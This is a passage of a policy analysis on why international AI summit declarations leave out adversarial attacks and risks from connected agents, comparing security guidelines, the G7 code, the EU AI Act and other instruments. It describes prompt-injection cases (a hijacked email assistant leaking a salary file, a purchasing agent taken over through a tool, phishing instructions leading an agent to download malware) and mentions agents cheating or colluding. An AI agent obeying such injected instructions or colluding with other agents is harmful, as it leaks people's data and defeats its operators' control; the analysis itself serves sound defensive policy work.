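This argument cannot justify the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments covered seven broad themes without naming any catastrophic danger or violation of rights. It also does not settle which risks belong on a short list. Harris's examples and the biological weapons risk that ministers raised in Seoul are both serious, and a government that chooses between them should explain its choice to the people it leaves out.

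Governments could give that reason without making their declarations much longer. The Paris signatories excluded military AI in one sentence. A declaration on frontier AI could similarly name the other bodies to which it leaves bias, jobs or market power. Critics would then know where to take their complaints and could check whether those bodies were dealing with them.

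## Why negotiated texts leave risks out

Most of the declarations leave out attacks and connected systems. The way governments write a declaration together helps explain these omissions, but lack of space can't.

### From the host's draft to the final text

The host of a summit writes a draft and sends it to the invited governments, whose officials reply with objections and requests. The host can delete a disputed passage, soften it, move it to a side document that only willing governments sign, or keep it and lose a signature. The host keeps revising until none of the governments it most wants to sign is threatening to refuse. Those governments therefore have something close to a veto, though no government has a formal one.

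In this process, it is easier to remove a sentence than to add one, because every other government has to accept an addition, while only the host has to agree to a removal. Brazil seems to have run into this problem in New Delhi. According to CircleID's *AI*, an opinion piece by the Brazilian policy specialist James Görgen, President Lula disliked the absence of any reference to the United Nations or multilateralism, but Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. Görgen names no source for this. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, confirms that both references are missing but relies on Görgen for Lula's reluctance.

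A larger group makes cuts more likely. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of finding a particular sentence unacceptable, independently of the others, and the host deletes any sentence that even one government rejects. The sentence has a 57% chance of surviving among the 28 countries at Bletchley (0.98^28), but only a 16% chance among 90 countries (0.98^90). Real governments coordinate with their allies, and a host can ignore a minor objector, so these figures only illustrate how quickly rare objections add up.

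The Paris statement's passage on companies' voluntary commitments became weaker during drafting. In an early version seen by MLex, the signatories "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress" on those commitments. In the final statement, they only "note" them. Because the companies had promised red-teaming in Seoul, the deleted monitoring pledge was probably the closest the Paris text came to a measure against attacks. The final statement also dropped a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

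*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported six days before the summit that the drafts had also become less ambitious on human rights, job protection and the environment. But risks can also be missing because the host never proposed them. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January 2025 that already barely mentioned AI risks.

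### What changed in the New Delhi draft

For New Delhi, European documents make it possible to compare a late draft with the adopted text. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) shows that on 15 January the European Commission was still planning to join talks on a declaration. By 10 February, national officials in Brussels had a "revised" draft, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later, the Council of the EU circulated the same wording for endorsement. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the adopted text, which differs from the draft as follows:

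| Draft of 10 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| "centered" | "centred" |
| No comma before "in order to accelerate" | Comma added |
| Blanks for the number and names of the endorsers | No number, but a list of 90 countries and two organisations |

In the last eleven days before publication, somebody corrected the English and the organisers filled in the names. The paragraph on security did not change, so governments did not remove a reference to attacks during that time.

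The organisers of India's 2026 AI summit spent some of the time before releasing its declaration collecting signatures. The declaration was due on Friday 20 February, but Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reported that they had still not released it on Saturday afternoon. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said on Friday that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said.

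The comparison does not cover changes made before 10 February, and the word "revised" implies at least one earlier version. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", apparently under external pressure. DGA Group, an advisory firm, does not identify its source or the governments responsible, but its account is consistent with the February draft, which already uses the new name. The draft also has the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", whereas the working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

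Negotiators therefore probably removed the word "safety" on purpose. There is no comparable evidence that they removed a sentence about attacks. An earlier draft may have contained one, or nobody may ever have proposed it.

### The trade-off between signatories and stringency

Vaishnaw wanted as many signatories as possible, but Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) observes that accommodating a large group usually leads to "incessant dilution of language". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, considers the wide support deliberate, because the declaration's playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

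The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep treaties because they have agreed to do little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little because states keep most of their treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that a treaty that demands real sacrifices gives its members a reason to cheat, and therefore needs enforcement. States can be similarly cautious about what they promise in declarations, since breaking a clear promise is embarrassing.

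Suppose five states will accept a text with a stringency of at most 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2. If they all have to sign the same text, its stringency cannot exceed the limit of the most reluctant signatory. One crude measure of what the text achieves is the number of signatories multiplied by the stringency:

| Signatories | Highest possible stringency | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
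| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

A host who wants the most signatures chooses the last row and gets 10. Leaving out the two most reluctant states would have given 15.

But the product counts all states equally. If the most reluctant state is a leading AI power, its signature may matter more than the others'. Once it counts for more than three and a half ordinary states, the text that all five sign scores higher. Including rivals may also help them understand each other's intentions or agree on something stricter later, and the product leaves out both benefits. But it overstates the effect of promises that states would have kept anyway, as when all five would have reached a stringency of 2 without any text.

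The example also assumes that every state must accept the same duties. Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off disappears if members can commit to different levels. In the example, each state would then promise what it is willing to do, for a total of 8 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 25.

Summit hosts already use side documents alongside the main declaration. At New Delhi, 25 countries and organisations endorsed a separate charter on access to AI resources, according to Singh and colleagues. Hosts could put specific measures against prompt injection in such a document without losing signatures on the main declaration.

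Some strict terms also deter states from joining more than others do. In *Is There a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and offers of assistance encouraged countries to join. If this also holds for AI declarations, the French may have gained few signatures by dropping the monitoring of companies' promises. But environmental treaties are only loosely comparable to AI declarations, and the United States objects to AI regulation in particular.

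The summits do not fit a simple trade-off between number of signatories and specificity very well. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration had far fewer signatories than the ministers' statement but was much less specific. The negotiators' identity and rank probably mattered more than their number. Ministers can discuss testing criteria in a way that heads of government rarely do, and China signed neither text.

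There is also disagreement about which states to start with. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom favoured starting with the most committed states and admitting others later, so that reluctant members could not weaken the initial agreement. Stuart Russell's hope of building binding commitments on voluntary ones implies starting with broad support and strengthening the commitments later. The record so far does not favour that order, since the named dangers disappeared from the texts as support grew, but four summits in less than three years are a short trial.

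### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Law Gazette points to a speech at the summit in which Vice President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that the Americans had raised concerns about the statement's wording, which included the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

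RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States had apparently insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version, distributed by CNW (2025), welcomes further work on the UN's international scientific panel, and the signatories also discussed AI's energy use. If the Times was right, the final version met only the demand on existential risk, and the United States still did not sign. The leaked January draft had so little on risk that leaving out existential risk may have required no concession.

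Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. Its government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security, DW reported. A spokesman for the prime minister denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, government minister Twycross (2025) repeated these reasons and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

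The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found it hard to identify anything in the declaration that the UK government disagreed with.

Taken at face value, the two refusals mean that the Americans didn't sign because the French text asked for too much, and the British didn't because it offered too little. Weakening the text might have satisfied the Americans but would have given the British more to object to. The five-state example cannot represent this, because it assumes that every state would sign a weaker text.

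Britain later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is even vaguer, and this casts doubt on Britain's explanation. The British and American governments have made the same choice on the main declaration at all four summits. This is consistent with Britain following its ally, but four cases are too few to prove it, and both countries may have endorsed the New Delhi text simply because they wanted good relations with India.

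The American change of course is easier to understand, because the administration that had refused to sign in Paris could endorse the New Delhi declaration without changing its policy. The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", Dawn reported. The declaration contains nothing that resembles governance. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers promise to respect "national sovereignty" without mentioning the UN.

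The circumstances differed as well as the wording. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and the United States had plenty to gain from it. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, and signed a joint statement with Washington in favour of a business-friendly approach to AI. Rejecting the host's declaration the next day would have been awkward for the United States. Its endorsement therefore shows that it will accept a text without duties, but does not show which risks it would allow such a text to name.

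### Other possible reasons for the omission

A focus on frontier AI may explain why the drafters at Bletchley left out adversarial attacks in 2023, but not why governments left them out in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The focus may have led the Bletchley drafters to consider what a model can do rather than how it can be attacked, which would explain why they treated cybersecurity as a field in which AI might cause harm. But the ministers in Seoul had the same focus and still named adversarial attacks. The governments in Paris and New Delhi largely abandoned the focus and didn't name them.

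Governments may also have left attacks to their security agencies, which publish technical guidelines. Britain's separate cybersecurity agreement in Paris fits this explanation. Governments also object to duplication in these negotiations. DGA Group reports that the EU withheld support from some New Delhi initiatives because they overlapped with the UN's work.

However, the signatories never say that they are leaving attacks to other bodies, although they did say this about military AI in Paris. Cyber officials in Brussels probably had a chance to raise the subject, since the Council of the EU filed its copies of the AI Action Summit statement and the New Delhi draft under "CYBER" as well as "TELECOM". A division of labour is plausible, but it seems to have come more from habit than from a deliberate decision.

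It is harder to believe that governments were waiting for more scientific evidence. The only real support is in the New Delhi text, whose endorsers consider it important to deepen "our understanding of the potential security aspects". Attacks on AI were already well known by 2023, when anyone with a chatbot could try a published jailbreak. The evidence that AI might escape human control was much weaker then, but the Bletchley signatories still named that danger. Uncertainty is a better reason for not setting a standard, because without a common scale for jailbreaks, negotiators had no accepted limit to copy into a declaration.

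Resistance to specific duties is the explanation with the most evidence. That evidence includes the weakened passage on monitoring, Kratsios's rejection of global governance, and a longer history of lobbying in Europe. Kraus recounts that France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to argue for voluntary self-regulation. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its founders, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". France was moving away from regulation more than a year before it hosted the summit, and before Donald Trump's re-election.

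Kraus thinks industry lobbying has probably helped to turn international discussion away from risks. But his evidence concerns the AI Act and does not show that a company changed the wording of any summit declaration. Companies also made more specific promises in Seoul than governments did. They seem to object less to measures such as red-teaming than to governments requiring them.

This resistance explains weak verbs better than missing risks, because a government can write "we recognise the danger of prompt injection" without promising anything. Political associations may explain why some words that commit governments to nothing are still left out. According to Kraus, some American Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which would give a host who wanted the US to sign a reason to avoid the phrase. But "adversarial attack" has no such reputation, and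 the Trump administration wants to be seen as strong on security.

The most likely explanation for the missing attacks is therefore that no government with enough influence pushed to include them. The hosts had other priorities, and the guests saved their bargaining power for subjects they cared about more, such as sovereignty or the role of the UN. A host could fix this by including the attacks in the first draft, since another government would then have to object to remove them.

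### The case for vague texts

Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* defends the Bletchley Declaration, arguing that its "very blandness" allowed China, the United States and the EU to sign it together. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe it as the first major international declaration on AI safety to have both American and Chinese support. By signing, the two rivals publicly acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A stricter text might have lost China's support, since Forrester notes that China did not join a separate proposal at the summit on testing models.

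Defenders also point to the summit's practical results. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute there, and Singh and colleagues describe a "Bletchley effect" that led other governments to set up their own. The participants also supported a shared scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that the summits were never structured to produce binding standards and concentrated on results like these.

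The declaration deserves only part of the credit for the institutes. According to Kraus, Britain announced £100 million in early 2023, months before the summit, for the taskforce that became its institute. Britain and the United States could also have created their institutes without China's agreement. The scientific report is a better example of what the declaration achieved, because it needed support from many governments to be more than a British publication. But signing did not guarantee lasting goodwill toward the report. MLex reported that a Chinese envoy disparaged it in Paris.

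The defence is weaker for New Delhi. DGA Group found no concrete progress there on standards, benchmarks or evaluations, except for the unfinished Trusted AI Commons. China endorsed the declaration but sent relatively few people, so rivals came together more by endorsing the same text than by meeting in person.

China may have signed the Bletchley declaration only because it was vague about duties, but the declaration names several dangers, so vagueness about dangers was not a condition of China's signature. China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement, but the plans for thresholds were a much more likely obstacle than a few words about robustness.

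## Other rules and bodies that cover the omitted risks

Defenders of the declarations can reply to Thacker that a summit text does not need to mention prompt injection if a security agency, a law or a treaty already deals with it. This reply holds only if the other instrument covers the same danger, applies to whoever could prevent it, and is already in effect.

### Advice from the security agencies

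Less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, cybersecurity agencies published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which cover both subjects Thacker had found missing. The British and American agencies led the work. The copy from the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) lists agencies from 18 countries, 13 of which had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The agencies name prompt injection and data poisoning, and warn that attackers can reconstruct a model or its training data by querying it. They advise companies to release a model or system only after security tests such as red-teaming. Their advice applies to all machine learning, so it covers image classifiers, which a focus on frontier AI leaves out.

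They also deal with connected systems. If an AI component has to change files or send output elsewhere, its provider should restrict what it can do and give it no more access than it needs. Companies should keep sensitive code and data in separate environments, and treat models from other suppliers as untrusted code. They should treat the risk as critical where a break-in could leak confidential information. That description easily covers the theft of one company's salary file, which was too small for the Seoul ministers' thresholds.

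The agencies also say who should act, which the summit governments mostly avoided doing. Users usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks, so the agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain. They say a provider that can't remove a risk should tell those customers about it.

The guidelines are the best evidence for the defenders' reply. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, linked to the Bletchley Declaration when it introduced them. Governments that had left prompt injection out of the declaration agreed to name it in the guidelines within the month, so disagreement about the danger can't explain the omission.

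But the guidelines are voluntary, and the agencies often qualify their recommendations with "appropriate" or "if necessary". Their advice had been public for two years when Cline set up its AI bug-sorting process. Cline would have protected its publishing passwords if it had restricted the AI's actions or kept that process apart from the one with the passwords, as the agencies advised.

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States followed this with advice on AI agents, released on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). One of the first examples in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is similar to the email assistant case. In it, an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email, and an agent that monitors the mailbox downloads malware. The agencies advise organisations never to give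 an agent broad access to sensitive data and to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so letting an assistant open the salary file goes against both recommendations.

In another of their examples, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

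The agencies warn more clearly than any summit text that security risks often come from interactions between components, and that analysing each component separately is not enough. This principle underlies Thacker's claim about systems. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which the analyst starts with a loss to prevent, such as the leak of the salary file, and maps who or what controls each action. The analyst then looks for circumstances in which an action could cause the loss even though every component works as designed.

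The agencies also say that existing tests of agents may give different results after minor changes of wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They think these problems make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A government that wanted to make such tests compulsory would therefore have trouble setting a pass mark.

Agencies from only five countries backed the advice on AI agents, compared with agencies from 18 countries for the earlier guidelines. The five countries have long shared intelligence and often publish together, so the smaller number does not show that others objected.

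### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration. It asks developers to test their systems with methods such as red-teaming, to look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and to protect model weights. Its list of risks includes the effects of AI systems interacting with other systems and using tools, which is close to Thacker's second subject. The Bletchley Declaration leaves that subject out, though all seven G7 governments signed it.

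The resemblance is only partial, though. The code's example of this risk is an AI that can control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. A developer could take that as an instruction to look for dangerous abilities, and never test whether a stranger can hijack the tools of a less capable assistant. The security agencies also note in their reading list that the code is meant for organisations developing the most advanced systems, so Cline, which built its bug-sorting process on another company's model, would have had little reason to think it applied to them.

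The code is voluntary. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common OECD questionnaire about how they follow it, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but reporting is also voluntary, and a company can describe its red-teaming at length without revealing how often the attacks succeeded.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding instrument here that already applies to companies. It sets separate duties for AI systems and AI models, and the duties that best match Thacker's complaint do not apply yet.

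Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. These systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance. The article lists several attacks that providers should counter where appropriate, including data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidential information. It does not mention prompt injection, but an outsider who hides instructions for a system is plainly trying to alter its output.

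These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. The legislators wanted technical standards to be ready before enforcement began. That is reasonable, given how poor the tests of agents still are, but it means that in December 2026 no provider of a high-risk system has to meet Article 15.

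The duties on models are further along, having applied since August 2025. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, which tracks AI regulation, reported that the political agreement on the omnibus left that date unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the omnibus also expanded the Office's role in enforcement. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

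A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their safeguards must withstand jailbreaks, and they must also consider the tools a model can use. Signing is optional, but developers that refuse must still comply with the Act.

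The code is much more specific about jailbreaks than any summit declaration, but it requires no particular success rate, and its jailbreak requirement applies only to safeguards against systemic risk. Article 55 covers a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen, but probably not a prompt injection that steals one salary file.

Neither set of duties therefore covers the company's use of the email assistant. The model inside the assistant may come under Article 55, but the company that connects it to its mailbox has not developed a model with systemic risk, and an ordinary office assistant is not a high-risk system. If the company used the same assistant, with the same permissions, to rank job applicants, Article 15 would apply from December 2027. EU data protection law requires the company to keep its employees' salary data secure whatever software it uses, and employees can complain if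 it doesn't. But the law does not specifically require the company to test, before using the assistant, whether it can be hijacked.

The Act partly addresses Thacker's complaint that open-source developers would ignore the Bletchley guidelines. According to Cooley, it applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that never agreed to any summit text can still have duties under the Act if its model is large enough and available in Europe.

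### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its treaty on AI, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, for signature in September 2024. The treaty would require states to regulate the use of AI themselves.

The treaty is hardly more specific about attacks than the New Delhi Declaration. Under Article 12, each state is to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. These "could include" security requirements. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds some detail, including references to robustness, cybersecurity and systems that are "secure and safe by design". Its discussion of discrimination also mentions attackers who manipulate an AI system to make it biased. It does not discuss prompt injection under reliability.

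The treaty is more useful for connected systems because it requires states to regulate AI systems rather than models. Under Article 16, states must consider the context in which people use a system and, where appropriate, require tests before its first use and again after significant changes. For example, if a welfare office gave its chatbot access to claimants' files, it might have to test the chatbot again, because the new access is arguably a significant change even though the model is the same. No summit text includes a similar provision.

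The treaty also has large exceptions. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will probably add little for companies there. According to a commentary in SecurityWeek, good lawyers will always be able to use the treaty's caveats to benefit their employers.

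In any case, the treaty is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three that are. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four had ratified on 24 October, it could not have come into force before 1 February 2027.

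### Joint tests and scientific reports

The summits also led to bodies that study the omitted risks without regulating them. After the Seoul summit, institutes from several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network has since removed "Safety" from its name, as the British institute did, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

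In July 2025 the network published results from its third joint testing exercise, the first to focus on agents. The UK AI Security Institute lists participants from Britain, Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. They tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The participants gave tasks from public benchmarks, in several languages, to agents built on several models, some open-weight.

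The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, not to find out which models were safest. Singapore AISI, the country's safety institute, describes the goal as a common approach to multilingual testing. A common approach is useful because two governments that test the same agent differently may reach opposite conclusions without knowing why. But the results do little to help a buyer decide whether a particular agent is secure, and no company had to pass the tests.

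The choice of subjects also leaves part of Thacker's complaint unanswered. An agent may leak information by mistake or because somebody attacked it, and a test for leaks need not include an attacker. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). As at Bletchley, "cybersecurity" could refer to an agent's skill at hacking or its resistance to attack, and an agent that is good at hacking tasks may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

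The *International AI Safety Report* describes attacks on models and agents in detail, but it does not recommend particular policies, and no government has to respond to its findings.

The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from all five UN regions. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

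The panel's warning concerns both the strength of safeguards and the danger of the models behind them, so it is compatible with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that jailbreaking has become much slower. A safeguard may take longer to break than last year's while the model behind it becomes dangerous even faster, so that each successful jailbreak does more harm.

The two scientific reports are not entirely independent, because Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and also introduced the UN report with the journalist Maria Ressa. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common. The UN panel's advantage is that every UN member, including countries that no summit host has invited, can use its findings.

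The panel also notes that if governments wait for clear evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act. This matters less for prompt injection than for groups of interacting agents, where most of the evidence still comes from experiments. The panel will publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument or body | Attacks | Connected systems | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
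|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security guidelines, 2023 | Prompt injection, poisoning, model extraction | Limits on actions and access | Nobody | Available as advice |
| Advice on agents, 2026 | Prompt injection, hijacked agents, stolen credentials | The main subject | Nobody | Available as advice |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Red-teaming, protection of weights | Tool use, as a source of severe harm | Nobody | Voluntary, with OECD reporting |
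| AI Act, high-risk systems | Poisoning, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality | The whole system, but only in certain uses | Mainly providers on the EU market | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Partly, through the code of practice | Developers of the largest models on the EU market | Applies, with enforcement since August 2026 |
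| Council of Europe convention | Security in general | Context of use, and tests after significant changes | States that ratify it | Not in force |
| Network's joint tests | Leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Single agents with tools | Nobody | Third exercise published in July 2025 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Detailed evidence | Detailed evidence | Nobody | 2026 edition available |
| UN scientific panel | A warning about safeguards | Part of a broader assessment | Nobody | Next annual report due by May 2027 |

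Officials have described attacks and connected systems in more detail than any summit declaration could hold, so the defenders are right that governments have not ignored them. But the defenders' reply fails on duties, because in December 2026 only one row of the table contains an enforceable AI-specific duty on companies, and that duty falls on the developers of the largest models. Companies have good advice on the connected systems that worried Thacker, but outside the high-risk uses they have no prospect of a specific duty under any of these instruments.

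The advice is also hard to find through the declarations. A small company that reads the New Delhi Declaration for guidance on "security in AI systems" will not learn where to find it.

### Agents that belong to different companies

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's AI sales agent, and nobody has tested the two together. Each company can test its own agent but can't see the other agent's instructions, tools or model, which the other company can change overnight.

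The security agencies' 2026 advice covers some of the danger. The agencies warn about criminals who publish malicious agents under names similar to those of genuine agents. They recommend that agents prove their identity to each other, and that organisations keep a register of trusted agents and refuse the rest. This would keep an impostor out of the negotiation. But proof of identity doesn't show whether a message is safe to act on. The genuine sales agent might have read a hidden instruction on a web page and passed it on.

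Much of the remaining advice assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. Such an organisation can keep a single log of their exchanges, limit what each agent may ask of the others, and run test attacks on several of them at once. The manufacturer cannot include its supplier's agent in these measures without the supplier's permission, which the supplier has commercial reasons to refuse.

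An appendix to the EU's code of practice includes a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems among the things developers should consider. This is unusually close to what researchers of multi-agent risk worry about. However, a developer assesses its model for large-scale harm, without knowing which companies' agents will meet. Even if the findings about the model are quite reassuring, the manufacturer may learn very little from them about this negotiation.

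Existing law may help after something goes wrong. Competition authorities can investigate if two companies' pricing agents keep prices high, although it could be hard to prove an agreement when neither company told its agent to make one. A contract could settle who pays if one agent misleads the other. Neither competition law nor such a contract requires anyone to test the agents together beforehand.

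Two voluntary texts therefore recognise parts of the risk from interactions between different companies' agents, but no one has both the duty to test those agents in combination and the access needed to do it. The international network would be a natural candidate to work out how to run such tests, since its members have already jointly tested single agents.

### Countries outside these arrangements

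China, India, Brazil and Russia have not joined any of the agreements above that deal with attacks. They contributed no agency to the 2023 guidelines, do not belong to the G7, and had not signed the convention by late October 2026. They do have rules of their own. China, for example, has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023.

People in these countries may still benefit from rules made elsewhere. If a developer tests a model to comply with the AI Act and sells the same version in India, its Indian customers get a tested model. This benefit doesn't extend to systems that local companies build on top of the model, or to models that developers never offer in Europe. Anyone can read the security agencies' advice, but a government that had no part in writing it has less reason to promote it.

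Kenya takes part in only some of these efforts. Its representatives helped test AI agents in 2025, which gives the country some influence on how governments measure these risks. But no Kenyan agency joined the 2023 guidelines, and Kenya has not signed the convention. If a Kenyan hospital connected an AI assistant to its patients' records, any duty to secure the assistant would have to come from national law.

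The defenders' reply is weakest for countries like these. The summits are among the few places where their governments negotiate texts on AI with the United States, Britain and the EU. Adding a sentence about attacks to the New Delhi Declaration would have repeated what British and American agencies already advise, but many of the other endorsers would have been agreeing to an international text on the subject for the first time.

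## How critics measure what a text covers

A critic can compare four summit declarations by reading them closely, but governments have produced many hundreds of other documents on AI. To compare those, researchers give each document a set of scores. *The MIT AI Governance Map* does this for more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works on the map with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive, which also holds the companies' Seoul commitments.

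The researchers choose a list of risks, score each document against it, check whether different coders give the same scores, and compare the results with what experts worry about. A different choice at any of these steps can change which risks look neglected.

### Choosing the risks

The map uses a list of 24 risks from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorted 1,612 descriptions of risks from 65 earlier classifications. One category covers weaknesses that let someone break into an AI system, take its data or manipulate its behaviour, and another covers people who use AI to develop malware or weapons. The Bletchley signatories did not separate these two kinds of risk when they wrote "cybersecurity".

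Connected systems are harder to categorize. The nearest category is multi-agent risks, which includes the cheating that spread among the agents in Vaid's experiments. It excludes the email assistant, a single agent with too many permissions, which a coder would probably file under security. A low count for multi-agent risks is therefore only indirect evidence that governments neglect connected systems.

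Specialists' lists of risks also have gaps. The classifications that Slattery and colleagues reviewed included 8 of the 24 risks on average, and none included all 24. Security weaknesses and attacks appeared in 37% of the classifications, and multi-agent risks in only 5%.

### Scoring the documents

Coders give each document one of three scores for each risk:

| Score | What the document contains |
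|---|---|
| None | No mention of the risk |
| Minimal | A brief mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific measures |
| Good | Detailed measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph |

A document counts as covering a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. A law that sets up an oversight committee, for example, does not cover failures of governance unless it also describes how oversight might fail.

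The scale partly rewards length. Suppose a declaration contained the single sentence "We will test every AI agent against prompt injection before we buy it." That sentence is too specific to be rated "minimal" but too short for a typical "good" rating. Summit texts are brief, so this problem affects them more than it affects a long statute.

People could not easily check 1,000 documents for 24 risks each, so a language model scores them. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) described a pilot with more than 950 documents. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An update in April 2026 brought the project past 1,000 documents.

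### Checking whether coders agree

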